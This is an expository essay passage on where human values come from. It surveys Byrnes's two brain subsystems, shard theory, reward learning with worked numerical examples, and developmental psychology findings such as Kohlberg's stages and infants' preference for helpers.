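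Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, part of a series he revised in January 2026. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum. He thinks its outputs are no more useful than chance until it starts to learn. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth. It contains the innate drives and sends the learning subsystem signals to learn from.

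Genes determine the learning subsystem's learning rules, its large-scale wiring and how fast each part learns at different ages, so it is not a blank slate. Byrnes compares the subsystem to memory, an innate ability that is no use until a person has something to remember.

The steering subsystem has its own crude senses. *Complex computation from developmental priors* treats mice's reactions to looming shapes and human fetuses' reactions to face-like ones as apparently hard-coded. Byrnes attributes the steering subsystem's visual processing mainly to the superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem that responds to simple patterns of shape and movement.

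### How a spider becomes frightening

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes explains how the subsystems work together, using the example of a man who is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider runs across the floor. A detector in his brainstem responds to the skittering movement by making his heart race and turning his eyes towards it. The detector contains no information about spiders, so a centipede would also set it off, while a venomous spider sitting still might not.

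It also takes control of his attention. The daydream stops, and his cortex begins to represent the spider, the corner it came from and perhaps its web. This matters because another part of the brain, probably in the amygdala, is about to learn from whatever he is thinking. Byrnes calls this part a short-term predictor. It uses signals from many neurons in the cortex to predict the bodily reaction. If it predicted 0.1 and the actual reaction was 1, the error is 0.9, and the predictor adjusts its connections so that similar thoughts will produce a higher prediction. If his attention had stayed on the daydream, the predictor might have learned to associate the fright with Taylor Swift.

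Byrnes adds that the predictor learns only while a person is attending to what they see. When the person remembers or imagines a spider, the predictor still makes predictions but does not update them, so a harmless daydream will not erase the fear.

The next day, a friend tells him there is a spider behind him. He sees no spider and his brainstem detector does not fire, but the word activates his concept of a spider. The predictor responds to the concept, and the steering subsystem acts on the prediction and makes his heart race. His genes did not have to specify where the concept was. They supplied a detector, a reaction and a predictor connected to both the cortex and the steering subsystem, and the predictor learned to respond to the concept.

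### Responding to another person's feelings

No simple detector can recognize every form of unhappiness in someone else. Byrnes thinks the brain solves this problem by briefly reusing what it has learned about its own feelings.

The process again begins with crude detectors, this time for human faces, voices and ways of walking. They turn on a signal in the steering subsystem that means, roughly, "I am thinking about a person". As with the spider, a predictor learns to turn on the same signal when an absent person comes to mind.

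Suppose an employee notices that Zoe, his tyrannical boss, looks tense. Normally, the parts of his cortex that represent feelings have to match the state of his own body. Byrnes proposes that the signal for thinking about a person withdraws attention from the body for a fraction of a second. The cortex can then represent whatever feeling fits the rest of his thoughts. Since those are about Zoe, it represents her tension.

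A predictor has learned from his own experience that this pattern in the cortex goes with real tension, and it now responds to Zoe's tension too. Because the signal for thinking about a person is on, the steering subsystem can treat the prediction as information about her. The predictor learns only when he is attending to his own body, so Zoe's feelings do not distort what it learns. A different predictor, which learns from what he sees, may predict that meetings with Zoe are stressful for him. His steering subsystem can therefore receive information about both his feelings about the meeting and hers.

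It still needs a rule for whether her feelings should please or upset him. In Byrnes's proposal, the brain rates people on a scale from enemy to friend and also registers how much is at stake in dealing with them. A simplified formula would be:

reward = *s* × *f* × *p*

Here *s* is how much is at stake, *f* is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and *p* is positive if the other person seems pleased and negative if she seems unhappy. The same circuit would produce both compassion and spite. If *s* is 1 and a friend with an *f* of 0.8 is unhappy, with a *p* of −0.5, the reward is −0.4, and the observer will want to help. If the unhappy person is an enemy with an *f* of −0.8, the reward is +0.4, and the observer will enjoy her unhappiness.

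In the roadside case, the woman's world model would predict a collision and activate her concept of pain. If her brain treats the toddler as a friend, she finds the thought of him being hit unpleasant and the thought of reaching him in time attractive. Her genes would not need to specify anything about cars. But Byrnes leaves much of the friend-or-enemy rating to circuits he has not worked out. He suggests that the brain rates a person closer to "friend" when good things happen around that person, which does not explain why someone would care about a child she has never met.

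Byrnes also thinks the circuit makes people want to be liked. When someone makes eye contact, they are usually thinking about the person they are looking at, so any pleasure they feel at that moment is often about that person. Byrnes later developed this idea under the name Approval Reward, which bears on how children adopt the values of people around them.

### How much of this is established?

The May 2026 preprint of Byrnes's proposal lists the neuroscience he relies on: visual detectors in the superior colliculus, learning from error signals in the amygdala, and the brainstem's influence on attention and on how fast other areas learn. He calls the way he combines them a sketch.

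Byrnes is less confident about the later parts of his account. He considers the two subsystems, the crude detectors, and the predictors "rock-solid". He feels "pretty good" about the control of attention and the method of reading other people's feelings. He calls the particular social circuits, including the one for compassion and spite, speculative and "oversimplified at best". Other researchers may not share his confidence even in the first group. Byrnes is unsure how many neuroscientists accept that the cortex learns from scratch, and he can only guess where in the brain the signal for thinking about a person is.

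Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes evidence for many innate teaching signals in the brain. A 2023 study in *Nature* found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if most of the detailed genetic instructions were for these regions and the cortex relied on learning. Other researchers have found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that help to produce loneliness and control mating. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of neuron that release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward, and these send separate signals to different parts of the fly's main learning centre. This evidence does not show that anyone reads another person's feelings in the way Byrnes proposes.

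Experiments on helping in animals do not settle the question either. Rats will free a restrained rat if they are friendly towards it. Byrnes thinks rats might have a compassion circuit, but he points out that a rat could help simply because it finds the other rat's happy squeaks rewarding.

### Does learning have innate content?

Many psychologists and philosophers think genes contribute much more to learning than Byrnes allows. Carruthers argues in *Innateness in Mind* that people have many innate learning systems, each specialized for a subject such as number, physical objects or the goals of other agents. By "innate" he means unlearned, and innate systems can still change. For example, newborns may be able to tell 5 things from 10, and they get better at such comparisons with practice.

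Some of the innate knowledge Carruthers proposes is close to a value. Infants look longer at events that surprise them, so psychologists use looking time to measure what they expect. By this measure, one-year-olds expect people to help a member of their own group even if that member has harmed an outsider. Carruthers thinks this expectation is probably innate, since infants have had little chance to learn about conflicts between groups. He also thinks humans have an innate system that helps them learn their society's norms and makes them want to follow those norms.

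Byrnes is more cautious about evidence from infants. By three months, a baby has had about 4 million waking seconds in which to learn. Researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue or stick out their tongues at anything interesting. When a baby has an unlearned ability, it could come from the brainstem. These are reasons to doubt that the one-year-olds' expectation is innate, but they do not explain how infants would have learned it.

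The dispute affects Turner's argument too. If Tooby and Cosmides are right that some concepts evolved, genes could build those concepts into predictable parts of the brain and connect feelings to them. Turner's argument works only for concepts that people learn, or that at least end up in unpredictable parts of the brain, so it cannot be used to show that a concept is learned.

The two sides are closer on how learning works. Byrnes says his view allows even 50,000 different learning algorithms in different parts of the cortex, as long as each started without useful outputs. Carruthers also gives learning a large role in what people value. For example, someone who vomits after eating a chicken salad may find chicken disgusting for a long time but still like salad. Nobody is born disgusted by chicken, but the disgust system seems to search memory for the most likely cause of the illness and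 learns from a single bad experience.

### What genes may supply instead of finished values

An intermediate position is that genes specify what is rewarding and what is easy to learn, and experience determines the rest. Shuvaev and colleagues describe a similar division in rat navigation. When rat pups first explore outside the nest, certain neurons already form a map of the space, each responding to a particular place. Rats are born with the tendency to form maps but have to learn each new one. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), some later versions of the bottleneck method also leave more to learning by having the artificial genome specify a range of likely strengths for each connection instead of a fixed value.

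On this view, genes can strongly influence human values without containing a description of what people will care about. They could make a child's cry hard to ignore, other people's pain unpleasant and local norms easy to absorb. Small genetic differences in the strength of these reactions could make some people more compassionate than others, which would contribute to the heritability that twin studies measure.

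## How do rewards and experience build values within one life?

A child who has drunk apple juice a few times will point at the fridge, ask for juice by name and cry when the carton is empty. Her genes made sweetness rewarding, but she had to learn to want juice. Research on reinforcement learning offers a simple rule for how such learning works, and several theories of human values start from it.

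### The learning rule

The learner keeps an estimate, *V*, of how much reward will follow from each situation. Whenever one situation leads to another, the learner adjusts the estimate for the one it has just left:

new *V*(before) = old *V*(before) + α × [reward + *V*(after) − old *V*(before)]

The part in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what the learner expected and what it has now received or come to expect. The learning rate, α, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the estimate moves. (Many versions also shrink *V*(after) a little, so that distant rewards count for less.)

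Suppose a child sees a juice pouch, picks it up and drinks, and the sweetness is worth 10 units of reward. Both estimates start at 0, and α is 0.5.

The first time, picking up the pouch brings no reward and the estimate for holding it is still 0, so the estimate for seeing it stays at 0. Drinking then raises the estimate for holding it to 0 + 0.5 × (10 − 0) = 5. The second time, the estimate for seeing it rises to 0 + 0.5 × (5 − 0) = 2.5, because holding it now has an estimate of 5. Drinking then raises the estimate for holding it to 5 + 0.5 × (10 − 5) = 7.5. The third time, the estimate for seeing it rises to 2.5 + 0.5 × (7.5 − 2.5) = 5, and the estimate for holding it rises to 7.5 + 0.5 × (10 − 7.5) = 8.75.

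| Round | Seeing the pouch | Holding the pouch | Prediction error on drinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 8.75 | 2.5 |

After many more rounds, both estimates will be close to 10. The sight of the pouch will have become attractive, even though the sight itself has no taste.

Something like this happens in the brain. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) described recordings from dopamine neurons in monkeys learning that a signal meant juice. At first the neurons fired when the juice arrived. After training they fired at the signal, and if the juice didn't come, they fired less than usual. Prediction errors would follow the same pattern.

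The rule also predicts forgetting. If somebody fills the pouches with tasteless water, the estimate for holding one falls from 8.75 to about 4.4 after one drink and 2.2 after two. A theory of values needs more than this rule, because many human values seem to last much longer than that without further reward, and because the estimates only forecast reward.

### Shard theory: from reflex to plan

Pope and Turner's shard theory makes three assumptions about the brain. The first, which Byrnes shares, is that the fine wiring of the cortex starts out mostly random. The second is that the brain constantly learns to predict what it will sense next, which builds its world model. The third is that reward strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led to it.

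Pope and Turner illustrate the theory with a baby and a pouch of juice. At first the baby has only reflexes. She happens to grab a pouch in front of her and taste the juice, and the reward makes her more likely to grab the next pouch she sees. She cannot yet look for one that is out of sight.

Later, her world model includes things she cannot see. One day she knows there is juice behind her and happens to turn round. Her old reflex makes her grab the juice and drink it, and the reward strengthens the turn as well as the grab. From then on, knowing there is juice behind her is enough to make her turn. She also learns to imagine the results of an action before she tries it. Planning this way often gets her juice, so reward strengthens that habit too.

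By this stage, many small influences on her decisions favour getting juice, and all of them came from similar rewards. Pope and Turner call such a collection a shard. A shard affects her most in situations like those in which it formed, so a pouch she can see tempts her more than the thought of one at home.

If her aunt is holding out her arms across the room, another shard favours plans that end in a hug. Pope and Turner describe the two shards as bidding for plans. A baby who kept turning back and forth between the juice and her aunt would get neither, so learning favours settling on one plan. They don't think of shards as little people with their own goals and beliefs, and they guess that most shards pursue anything only in the sense that a thermostat does.

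### Why juice and not reward?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that the baby usually won't end up wanting reward itself, with juice as a means to it. Suppose someone eats pizza with friends after work. Before the first bite, he thinks that it will be fun to see them, that the pizza place is close and that he should take out his wallet. The taste of the pizza triggers reward, which makes these thoughts more likely to guide him next time. If he wasn't thinking about his reward circuits, the reward can't strengthen thoughts about them.

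People can come to pursue reward if they often think about how rewarding things will be and act on those thoughts. Turner expects such motives to be fairly weak, because by the time people understand that they have a reward system, they already care about other things. For example, a woman's love for her dog gives her a reason to refuse a wire that delivers constant reward to her brain, because she can predict that it would make her stop looking after him.

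Shard theory predicts the result of a rat experiment that appears to be a counterexample. In the 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and gave the rats a lever that switched on the current. *Shard theory is it true for humans*, a review of the theory, recounts that some rats pressed the lever until they were exhausted and ignored food and water. Shard theory predicts this because each press strengthened the tendency to press, and a rat cannot foresee what the lever will do to it. Turner similarly advises keeping cocaine away from young children until they can understand addiction.

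Better evidence against Turner's view comes from a footnote in the same essay, where Turner thinks most people, unless they were very hungry, would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. In 2023, Turner also added a note limiting the essay to learning methods in which reward directly adjusts a learner's tendencies to act, and the brain may not work that way. Byrnes, in *New version of intro to brain like AGI safety*, describes the brain as using a world model to learn from reward. A brain that can predict reward could also plan to get it. Turner's argument explains how people can care about things other than reward, but it doesn't establish how much they care about reward itself.

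### Why a nearby child matters more than a distant one

The philosopher Peter Singer asks whether we should wade into a pond to save a drowning child if doing so would ruin an expensive pair of shoes. Most people say yes, but few donate the price of the shoes to save a child abroad.

Pope and Turner's explanation is that people care more about children they can see because they learned to care about children face to face. Perhaps genes supply a crude smile detector that triggers reward and a tendency to look at large eyes. If so, a person who plays with a toddler, or helps a lost boy find his parents at a fair, gets a reward when the child smiles. Almost all of these rewards come when the child is present, so the resulting shard is strongest when a child is in view and is hardly activated by a statistic about children in another country.

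The same reasoning could explain why people do not offer a thousand times as much to save a thousand children as to save one. They came to value helping children by helping them one at a time. The theory also applies to friendship. In CHAI's example, a friend's smile rewards the decision to spend time together, which creates an inclination to do so again that is strongest when the friend is nearby. Turner reports being more inclined to make plans with friends when already with them.

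An evolutionary psychologist would also predict more concern for a nearby child, because for most of human history a child nearby was more likely to be a relative or an ally's child. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to study people with unusual histories. If shard theory is right, someone who has spent years exchanging letters and photographs with children overseas should care more about distant children than her neighbours do. The researchers would also have to rule out that she began writing because she already cared.

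### Values that nothing seems to have rewarded

Rewards don't easily explain why some people care about things that will happen long after they are dead. The computer engineer Wei Dai raised this problem in a comment on Pope's *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022). Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, had argued that people easily come to value food, sex, love and revenge because they get frequent feedback about them. Dai replied that the philosopher Nick Bostrom seems to care about "astronomical waste", even though nobody has ever received a reward for preventing it. The term refers to the loss of all the lives that people could have lived in space if humanity had spread there sooner.

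Belrose answered that goals like this come from culture. People took thousands of years even to develop the concept of a long future that they could affect. That explains how Bostrom could think of such a goal, but not why he would care about it. A shard theorist could add that he already cared about people, and about following arguments to their conclusions, before he applied both concerns to the far future. His teachers and readers may have rewarded him for doing so. This account is plausible, but the theory is hard to test because almost any value can be traced back to some reward.

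One reader of Pope and Turner's original essay asked what the theory could not explain. The essay's example was that people do not become timid around sunflowers, because no ordinary history of rewards would teach them to. The reader replied that sunflowers might remind someone of calm places in the country and affect her behaviour that way. A defender of the theory reasonably asked how those memories would make anyone timid, but both sides were guessing about the history of rewards. The defender also conceded that the theory rules out few values, and suggested testing its assumptions instead. The theory would fail if brains did not learn from reward, or if mechanisms that evolved for particular purposes explained most of what people value.

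Evolutionary psychologists have a similar problem with untestable stories about the Pleistocene. Shard theorists are better placed to solve it because, as Pope points out, people are learning now, so researchers can observe them and run experiments.

### Learning from other people and from thought

*Shard theory is it true for humans* compares shard theory with what psychologists know about learning and finds it incomplete. Conditioning, in which rewards reinforce whatever came before them, is only one way people learn. Children imitate others from infancy, and the review suggests that most of the concepts behind people's long-term plans come from what others have told or shown them. Conscious thought can also override a habit, as when a man reaches for a carton of juice, remembers that it belongs to a colleague and stops.

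The review supports this with research on attention. In a 2016 experiment by Anderson and colleagues, participants searched for circles of particular colours, some of which earned them money. Colours that had earned them money caught their attention more quickly, especially in people who released more dopamine. This is what shard theory would predict. But people can also direct their attention deliberately, such as by deciding to concentrate on a lecture, and this seems to involve different brain networks.

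The objection is only partly fair. Shard theory already includes a world model that learns by prediction, and a child can add to it by listening to her parents. Pope and Turner also describe people who plan around their own impulses, such as a shopper who avoids the sweets aisle. On the podcast AXRP, Pope said that social feedback strongly influences which of their own motives people endorse. Someone might happily take a pill that made her better at one programming language than another, but she would refuse one that made her a worse person. But the theory lacks a detailed account of how imitation and argument create new values. It has no worked-out explanation of romantic jealousy, for instance.

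### Does shard theory explain kindness?

Shard theory takes much of its picture of the brain from Byrnes, but he thinks the theory doesn't explain human kindness. He points out that high-functioning sociopaths live in the same society as everyone else. Their parents and teachers presumably praised sharing and punished hitting too, so he thinks much of the difference must come from innate rewards. He would want to know exactly what those rewards are before accepting that learning produces kindness.

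One reply is that kindness needs no special reward, because people respond well to it almost everywhere. A man who moves from a village to a big city may stop quoting the Bible once it no longer wins approval, but people will still like him when he is kind to them. This explains why he is kind around other people. It explains less well why he would be kind when nobody notices, since without a reward that kindness should fade, as the child's interest in pouches of water does.

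In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes instead proposes an innate drive he calls Sympathy Reward, which builds on his proposed circuit for compassion and spite. Pope also accepts that innate rewards matter. When a reader asked about a snake with human intelligence that grew up among people, Pope answered that it would probably learn to value very different things because it would lack human reward circuits. Both therefore agree that an explanation of kindness must include innate rewards. But the smile detector is only a guess at the missing part of that explanation, and a person who merely found smiles rewarding might be just as content flattering people as helping them.

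### Reward as progress towards a goal

The learning rule takes the reward as given. In *Where Does Value Come From?*, Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield (2019) ask where the reward comes from. A programmer can give a machine points, but an animal has to generate its own rewards, and the same food can be worth a lot to it in the morning and nothing after lunch. They suggest that animals keep track of their current and desired states on several scales, such as hydration and warmth, and value whatever brings them closer to the desired states.

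In a simple version, the distance from a goal is the square of the gap between the current level and the target, and the reward is how much an action reduces that distance. Suppose a thirsty child's water level is 4, her target is 10 and each glass of juice adds 3. The first glass reduces the gap from 6 to 3, so the reward is 36 − 9 = 27. The second closes the gap, for a reward of 9. The third takes her 3 above the target, for a reward of −9. So she loves the first glass, likes the second and pushes the third away, even though the juice is the same.

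An experiment on rats provides evidence that bodily needs can change what an animal wants without new learning. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge (2013) taught rats that when a metal lever appeared, they would get a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and the rats learned to avoid the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats' bodies short of salt. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed to it and nibbled it, although the salt water had never tasted good to them. If past rewards alone determined what the rats wanted, they should still have avoided the lever. In the discussion of Pope and Turner's essay, a defender of shard theory agreed that such a result counts against a version of the theory based only on reward and prediction.

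Juechems and Summerfield's account works well for needs like thirst, which have a natural target, but less well for goals that differ between people. If a woman wants to be a good doctor, every exam she passes may feel rewarding because it brings her closer to that goal, but this doesn't explain how she acquired it. According to shard theory, she might have acquired it because people praised her as a child for looking after others.

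### Reward as evidence

In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024), John Wentworth and David Lorell reverse the usual relationship between reward and values. They start by observing that people are often unsure what they value and can be wrong about it. In their view, a person's brain treats reward as evidence about her values, much as we treat a thermometer reading as evidence about the temperature.

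Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that she values painting for its own sake. If she does, an afternoon of painting has an 80% chance of feeling good, and if she doesn't, the chance is 30%. After a pleasant afternoon, the probability that she values it is 0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3), or about 73%. If she then learns that her tea contained a drug that makes everything feel good, the afternoon is no longer evidence and she should go back to 50%.

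The basic learning rule has no such step, because it registers the reward whatever the cause. Wentworth and Lorell's account therefore fits how people talk about drugs, flattery and bad relationships when they say that something felt right but wasn't what they wanted. It also gives conscious thought the role that critics find missing from shard theory. Its weakness is that it requires values to exist already, so that reward can be evidence about them. If reward helped create the woman's love of painting, she did not simply discover it, and she may have been changing what she valued while finding out what it was.

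### Do experiences change people for decades?

Most of this evidence concerns rats, monkeys and single decisions. In *Depression Babies*, Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel (2011) used stock market returns to study whether rewards in ordinary life have lasting effects on people. From surveys of American households' finances from 1960 to 2007, they calculated the average stock return each person had lived through since birth. They estimated from the data how much weight to give older returns.

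In their formula, a return from *k* years ago gets a weight proportional to (age − *k*)^λ. With λ at 1.5, which is near their estimates, the return from when a 50-year-old was 20 still has some influence on her, but last year's return counts for nearly four times as much.

People who had lived through higher returns said they were more willing to take financial risks. They were also more likely to own stocks and put more of their money into them. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of experienced returns went with a roughly 10-percentage-point increase in the chance of owning stocks. The researchers controlled for age, income and survey year, so the result does not just reflect older people being cautious or everyone buying in a boom. In the early 1980s, young people had mostly experienced the bad markets of the 1970s, and they were less keen on stocks than older people. The gap had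 narrowed after the boom of the 1990s.

Later research supports the general finding. Miguel Ampudia and Michael Ehrmann (2017) found similar effects of experienced stock returns among households in the euro area. Samuli Knüpfer, Elias Rantapuska and Matti Sarvimäki (2017) studied Finland's depression of the early 1990s, which hit some workers much harder than others for reasons outside their control. Years later, those workers were less likely to own risky investments, even those whose own income, jobs and wealth had not suffered. People whose neighbours and relatives had done badly also avoided risk.

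These studies are good evidence that experience has lasting effects on choices, but weaker evidence that it changes values. Malmendier and Nagel found that people who had seen low returns also expected lower returns in future, so they could have avoided stocks without disliking risk any more than before. Willingness to take financial risks is also very different from concern for children. The effect on Finnish relatives and neighbours suggests that people learn from other people's losses as well as their own, which is hard to explain with a theory based on direct reward.

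### Shared drives and shared surroundings

On this account, people can have similar values without genes that encode them. Almost every child gets hungry, falls over, needs comfort and learns that other children stop playing with someone who hits them. If these children also have similar innate rewards, most of them could come to value friendship or fair play. So even if a value is universal, genes may not specify it.

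Genes still supply the rewards. Byrnes, for example, likes a certain brand of chocolate and the Charles River in Massachusetts. He thinks genes for taste and for a sense of beauty probably contribute to these preferences, and that he would like the river a bit more if his first kiss had been there.

Pope argues that once we know a person's reward circuits, how she learns and what surroundings she has lived in, we can learn nothing more about her values from her evolutionary history. A value is therefore closely tied to human nature when both the reward and the experiences behind it are nearly universal, as with the comfort of a friend's company. The tie is weaker when either varies, as with concern for children one has never met.

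## What do childhood and culture contribute?

The learning rule for reward treats a sip of juice as the same kind of event at age two and at age forty. Developmental psychologists think a person's values also depend on when an experience happens, what she has already learned, how mature her brain is, and whom she relies on at the time.

In 1932 Jean Piaget described an example in which the order in which children learn things matters. He told children about a boy who accidentally broke fifteen cups by opening a door, and another who broke one cup while sneaking jam. Younger children often thought the first boy was naughtier because he had done more damage, while older children blamed the second. A child who gives little weight to intentions will find it hard to learn that accidents deserve forgiveness, even if her parents explain it patiently. Maturation also matters, because toddlers are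 bad at stopping themselves. A two-year-old may grab a toy even if adults have often praised her for sharing.

Unlike an adult, a four-year-old can't move away from people whose values she dislikes. For years, a few adults decide what she eats, whom she meets and which stories she hears. They control many of her rewards and most of the situations in which she gets them.

### Kohlberg's stages and Turiel's two kinds of rule

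In the 1950s the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg began presenting boys with moral dilemmas. In the best-known one, a man called Heinz cannot afford the drug that might save his dying wife, and the druggist refuses to lower the price. Kohlberg asked whether Heinz should steal it, but he scored only the reasons the boys gave.

Lawrence Kohlberg sorted the reasons people give for their moral judgments into six stages. At stage one, a child worries about punishment; at stage two, about what they will get in return; at stage three, about the approval of people close to them; and at stage four, about law and order. At stage five, people appeal to rights and agreements that any society should respect, and at stage six, to universal principles.

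Anne Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues reported in 1983 on 58 boys they had interviewed repeatedly over twenty years. None had skipped a stage and few had moved backwards. But almost nobody reached stage six, and Kohlberg's team dropped it from the scoring manual. Researchers in other countries found the first four stages widely, but stage five mainly among educated people in cities. The early stages have therefore held up fairly well as a description of how people's reasons change, while the later ones look more like the product of a certain education than the natural end of growing up.

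Kohlberg's method also favoured children who could explain themselves. Elliot Turiel, who had worked with him, asked simpler questions. Would it be all right to hit someone if the school had no rule against it? What if the teacher said it was fine? Would it be all right to wear pyjamas to school? From about age three or four, children tend to say that hitting would still be wrong but that pyjamas would be fine if the teacher allowed them. If young children judged right and wrong only by obedience and punishment, they should have given the same answer about hitting as about pyjamas.

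Turiel thinks children learn to tell moral rules from conventions by seeing what happens when someone breaks them. A child who hits another sees him cry, and no teacher has to explain that it hurt. When a child wears the wrong clothes, nothing bad happens until an adult objects. Since hitting hurts everywhere, children in very different places could all conclude that it is wrong without inheriting that belief.

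Critics doubted that people everywhere divide up rules this way. Richard Shweder and colleagues reported in 1987 that many Hindus in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar thought it was seriously wrong for a widow to eat fish, which most Americans would consider her own business. Turiel and his colleagues replied that these Hindus believed eating the fish would cause harm, for instance by offending her dead husband's spirit, so they shared Americans' moral concern about harm but had different beliefs about the facts. In 1993 Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias tested this reply with stories designed so that no one was harmed, such as one about a family that eats its dog after a car kills it. Many participants in Brazil and Philadelphia, especially poorer ones, condemned the family anyway. Turiel's finding about young children has held up well, but his view that morality is only about harm,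 fairness and rights has not.

### Do infants prefer helpers?

The earlier a preference for kind people appears, the less time a child has had to learn it. In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden shape with eyes that tried and failed to climb a hill. A helper pushed it up from below, and a hinderer pushed it back down. When the infants could then reach for either one, all 12 of the six-month-olds chose the helper, as did 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds. If the six-month-olds had chosen at random, all 12 would have picked the helper in only about one experiment in 4,000. When the shape had no eyes and did not move by itself, infants showed no preference between the characters that pushed it.

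Some researchers concluded from this and similar studies that humans have an innate moral core that stays essentially intact throughout life and limits what later experience can change (*Moral Judgment and Action in Preverbal Infants and Toddlers*, 2014).

Other laboratories had mixed results. In 2012 Damian Scarf and colleagues pointed out that the climber bounced happily at the top of the hill after the helper pushed it there. When they made it bounce at the bottom instead, infants tended to choose the hinderer. Hamlin objected that their climber did not look up the hill, so the infants may not have realized it wanted to reach the top.

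*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, by Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, then reported a much larger test by ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same study together. Thirty-seven laboratories tested 1,018 infants between five and a half and ten and a half months old, of whom 567 met the conditions for the analysis. Only 49% preferred the helper, compared with 93% in 2007. When the characters pushed a lifeless object, 56% preferred the one that pushed it up. Neither of the new results differed reliably from chance. The laboratories used filmed shows instead of live puppets, which may have made the events harder to follow, but a preference as strong as the original one should still have appeared.

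Francesco Margoni and Luca Surian estimated in a 2018 meta-analysis that about two in three infants and toddlers choose the kinder character, but they also found signs that failed studies had gone unpublished. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) say in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* that such estimates still point to a preference when they include the recent failed studies. They tested 141 eleven-month-olds over Zoom, using a puppet that kept losing its ball instead of the hill. Infants looked more at a character that always returned the ball than at one that always took it away. When the characters acted out of character one time in five, the results were mixed if the odd action came last, and infants showed no preference if it came first.

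A weak preference for helpers may therefore exist by the end of the first year, at least in some set-ups, but it would fall far short of a moral core. A baby that age has been helped thousands of times, so she has had plenty of chances to learn that helpers are good to have around. Also, according to *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships*, some results that seem to show infants judging a character as nice or mean could instead show them working out who cares about whom.

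### Learning what to want from other people

Children also learn what to want by watching others. In one experiment, three- to five-year-olds received a plastic disc whenever they gave a correct answer. At first the discs made no difference to how well they did. After watching other children receive discs, they did better when they could earn one themselves.

Rigoli and Lennon (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, interpret this as imitation of a goal, in which the children inferred that the others wanted the discs and began to want them too. The children might also have guessed that the discs were useful for something. Rigoli and Lennon use "value" more broadly than usual, to mean how desirable a person finds any outcome as an end in itself.

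They combine this kind of imitation with learning from reward, which can also create new ends. Researchers taught rats that a visual signal came before sugar, then made the sugar repulsive by pairing it with a chemical that caused sickness. The rats still pressed a lever to see the signal, so apparently they no longer treated it as a means to get sugar. People can learn in a similar way from what happens to others, including characters in stories.

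A serf in medieval France might learn to dislike disobeying his lord because the lord punishes disobedience. He also copies his neighbours, whom he sees obeying, and learns to be shrewd from tales like *Little Red Riding Hood*. People are more likely to imitate someone who resembles them, is good at the task, has high status or intends to teach them, so Rigoli and Lennon suspect that people also adopt the goals of someone like that more readily.

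If the feudal system collapses, obedience will no longer bring the same rewards, and the serf's children will start to learn other values. But they will also imitate their elders, which slows the change. This could explain why values often outlast the conditions that produced them. The example only illustrates the theory, since nobody can test how a medieval serf learned. But researchers could look for the same delay among people whose laws or economy changed recently.

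### Sympathy and approval

Imitation doesn't explain why a child cares what anyone thinks of her, but Byrnes's proposed circuit for social drives would. He divides its effects by whether she regards another person as a friend or an enemy, and whether that person is thinking about her. Sympathy Reward makes a friend's happiness pleasant to her and a friend's suffering unpleasant. Approval Reward makes a friend's approval of her pleasant and disapproval unpleasant. Both are stronger for people she admires.

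These rewards can come from thought alone. If a man realizes that a puzzling remark from an hour ago was a compliment, he feels pleased now. Byrnes explains in *Social drives 1* why a brain might work this way. If seeing a spider were unpleasant but knowing it was there were not, someone could feel better by closing her eyes, and she would learn to do that instead of leaving the room.

The same mechanism could explain why people keep following norms, and keep being kind, when nobody is watching. A girl who finds a wallet in an empty street can imagine her father's face if he saw her keep it. The imagined disapproval is weaker than a real scolding, but it comes at once. If she imagines his approval as she hands the wallet in, she feels pride. Byrnes guesses that people may imagine others' reactions in this way 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing.

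Byrnes thinks approval also influences which desires people regard as their own. A woman might like both reading in bed and walking alone. If her friends admire walkers and make fun of readers, she will probably think of walking as what she really wants and of reading as a bad habit. If they admired readers instead, she might complain that restlessness keeps her from her books. In either case, her friends' norm has become her own once she wants to want what it requires. Her view of herself will affect what she uses willpower for and what she would change about herself if she could.

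Children take in the norms of only some of the people around them. Thirteen-year-olds often copy seventeen-year-olds because they admire them, and ignore forty-year-olds because they find them embarrassing. Even a rebel may be following the norms of a band or a film character.

Sympathy alone would be less reliable, because a person can escape the unpleasant feeling by looking away from someone who is suffering, or by deciding that the sufferer deserves it. Byrnes thinks approval is partly why people often help anyway, since they like to think of themselves as compassionate. The woman at the roadside might run partly because she can't bear the toddler's danger and partly because she would be ashamed if she just stood there.

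Many people do follow rules in private. In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo report online experiments with 14,034 participants. In the basic version, between 55% and 70% obeyed an arbitrary rule at a cost to themselves, although they were alone and anonymous and breaking it would have hurt nobody. This fits Byrnes's theory, but it fits others equally well. Participants may have obeyed out of habit, or out of respect for rules, which Gächter and colleagues count as a separate motive from meeting other people's expectations.

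### How could a norm begin?

One reader objected that approval can keep a norm going but seems unable to start one. The first person to punish a liar can't expect approval, because nobody yet sees punishing liars as a sign of valuing honesty. Sympathy for the liar's victims might be enough to start the practice, but it wouldn't explain why people mock strangers for their clothes, which harm nobody.

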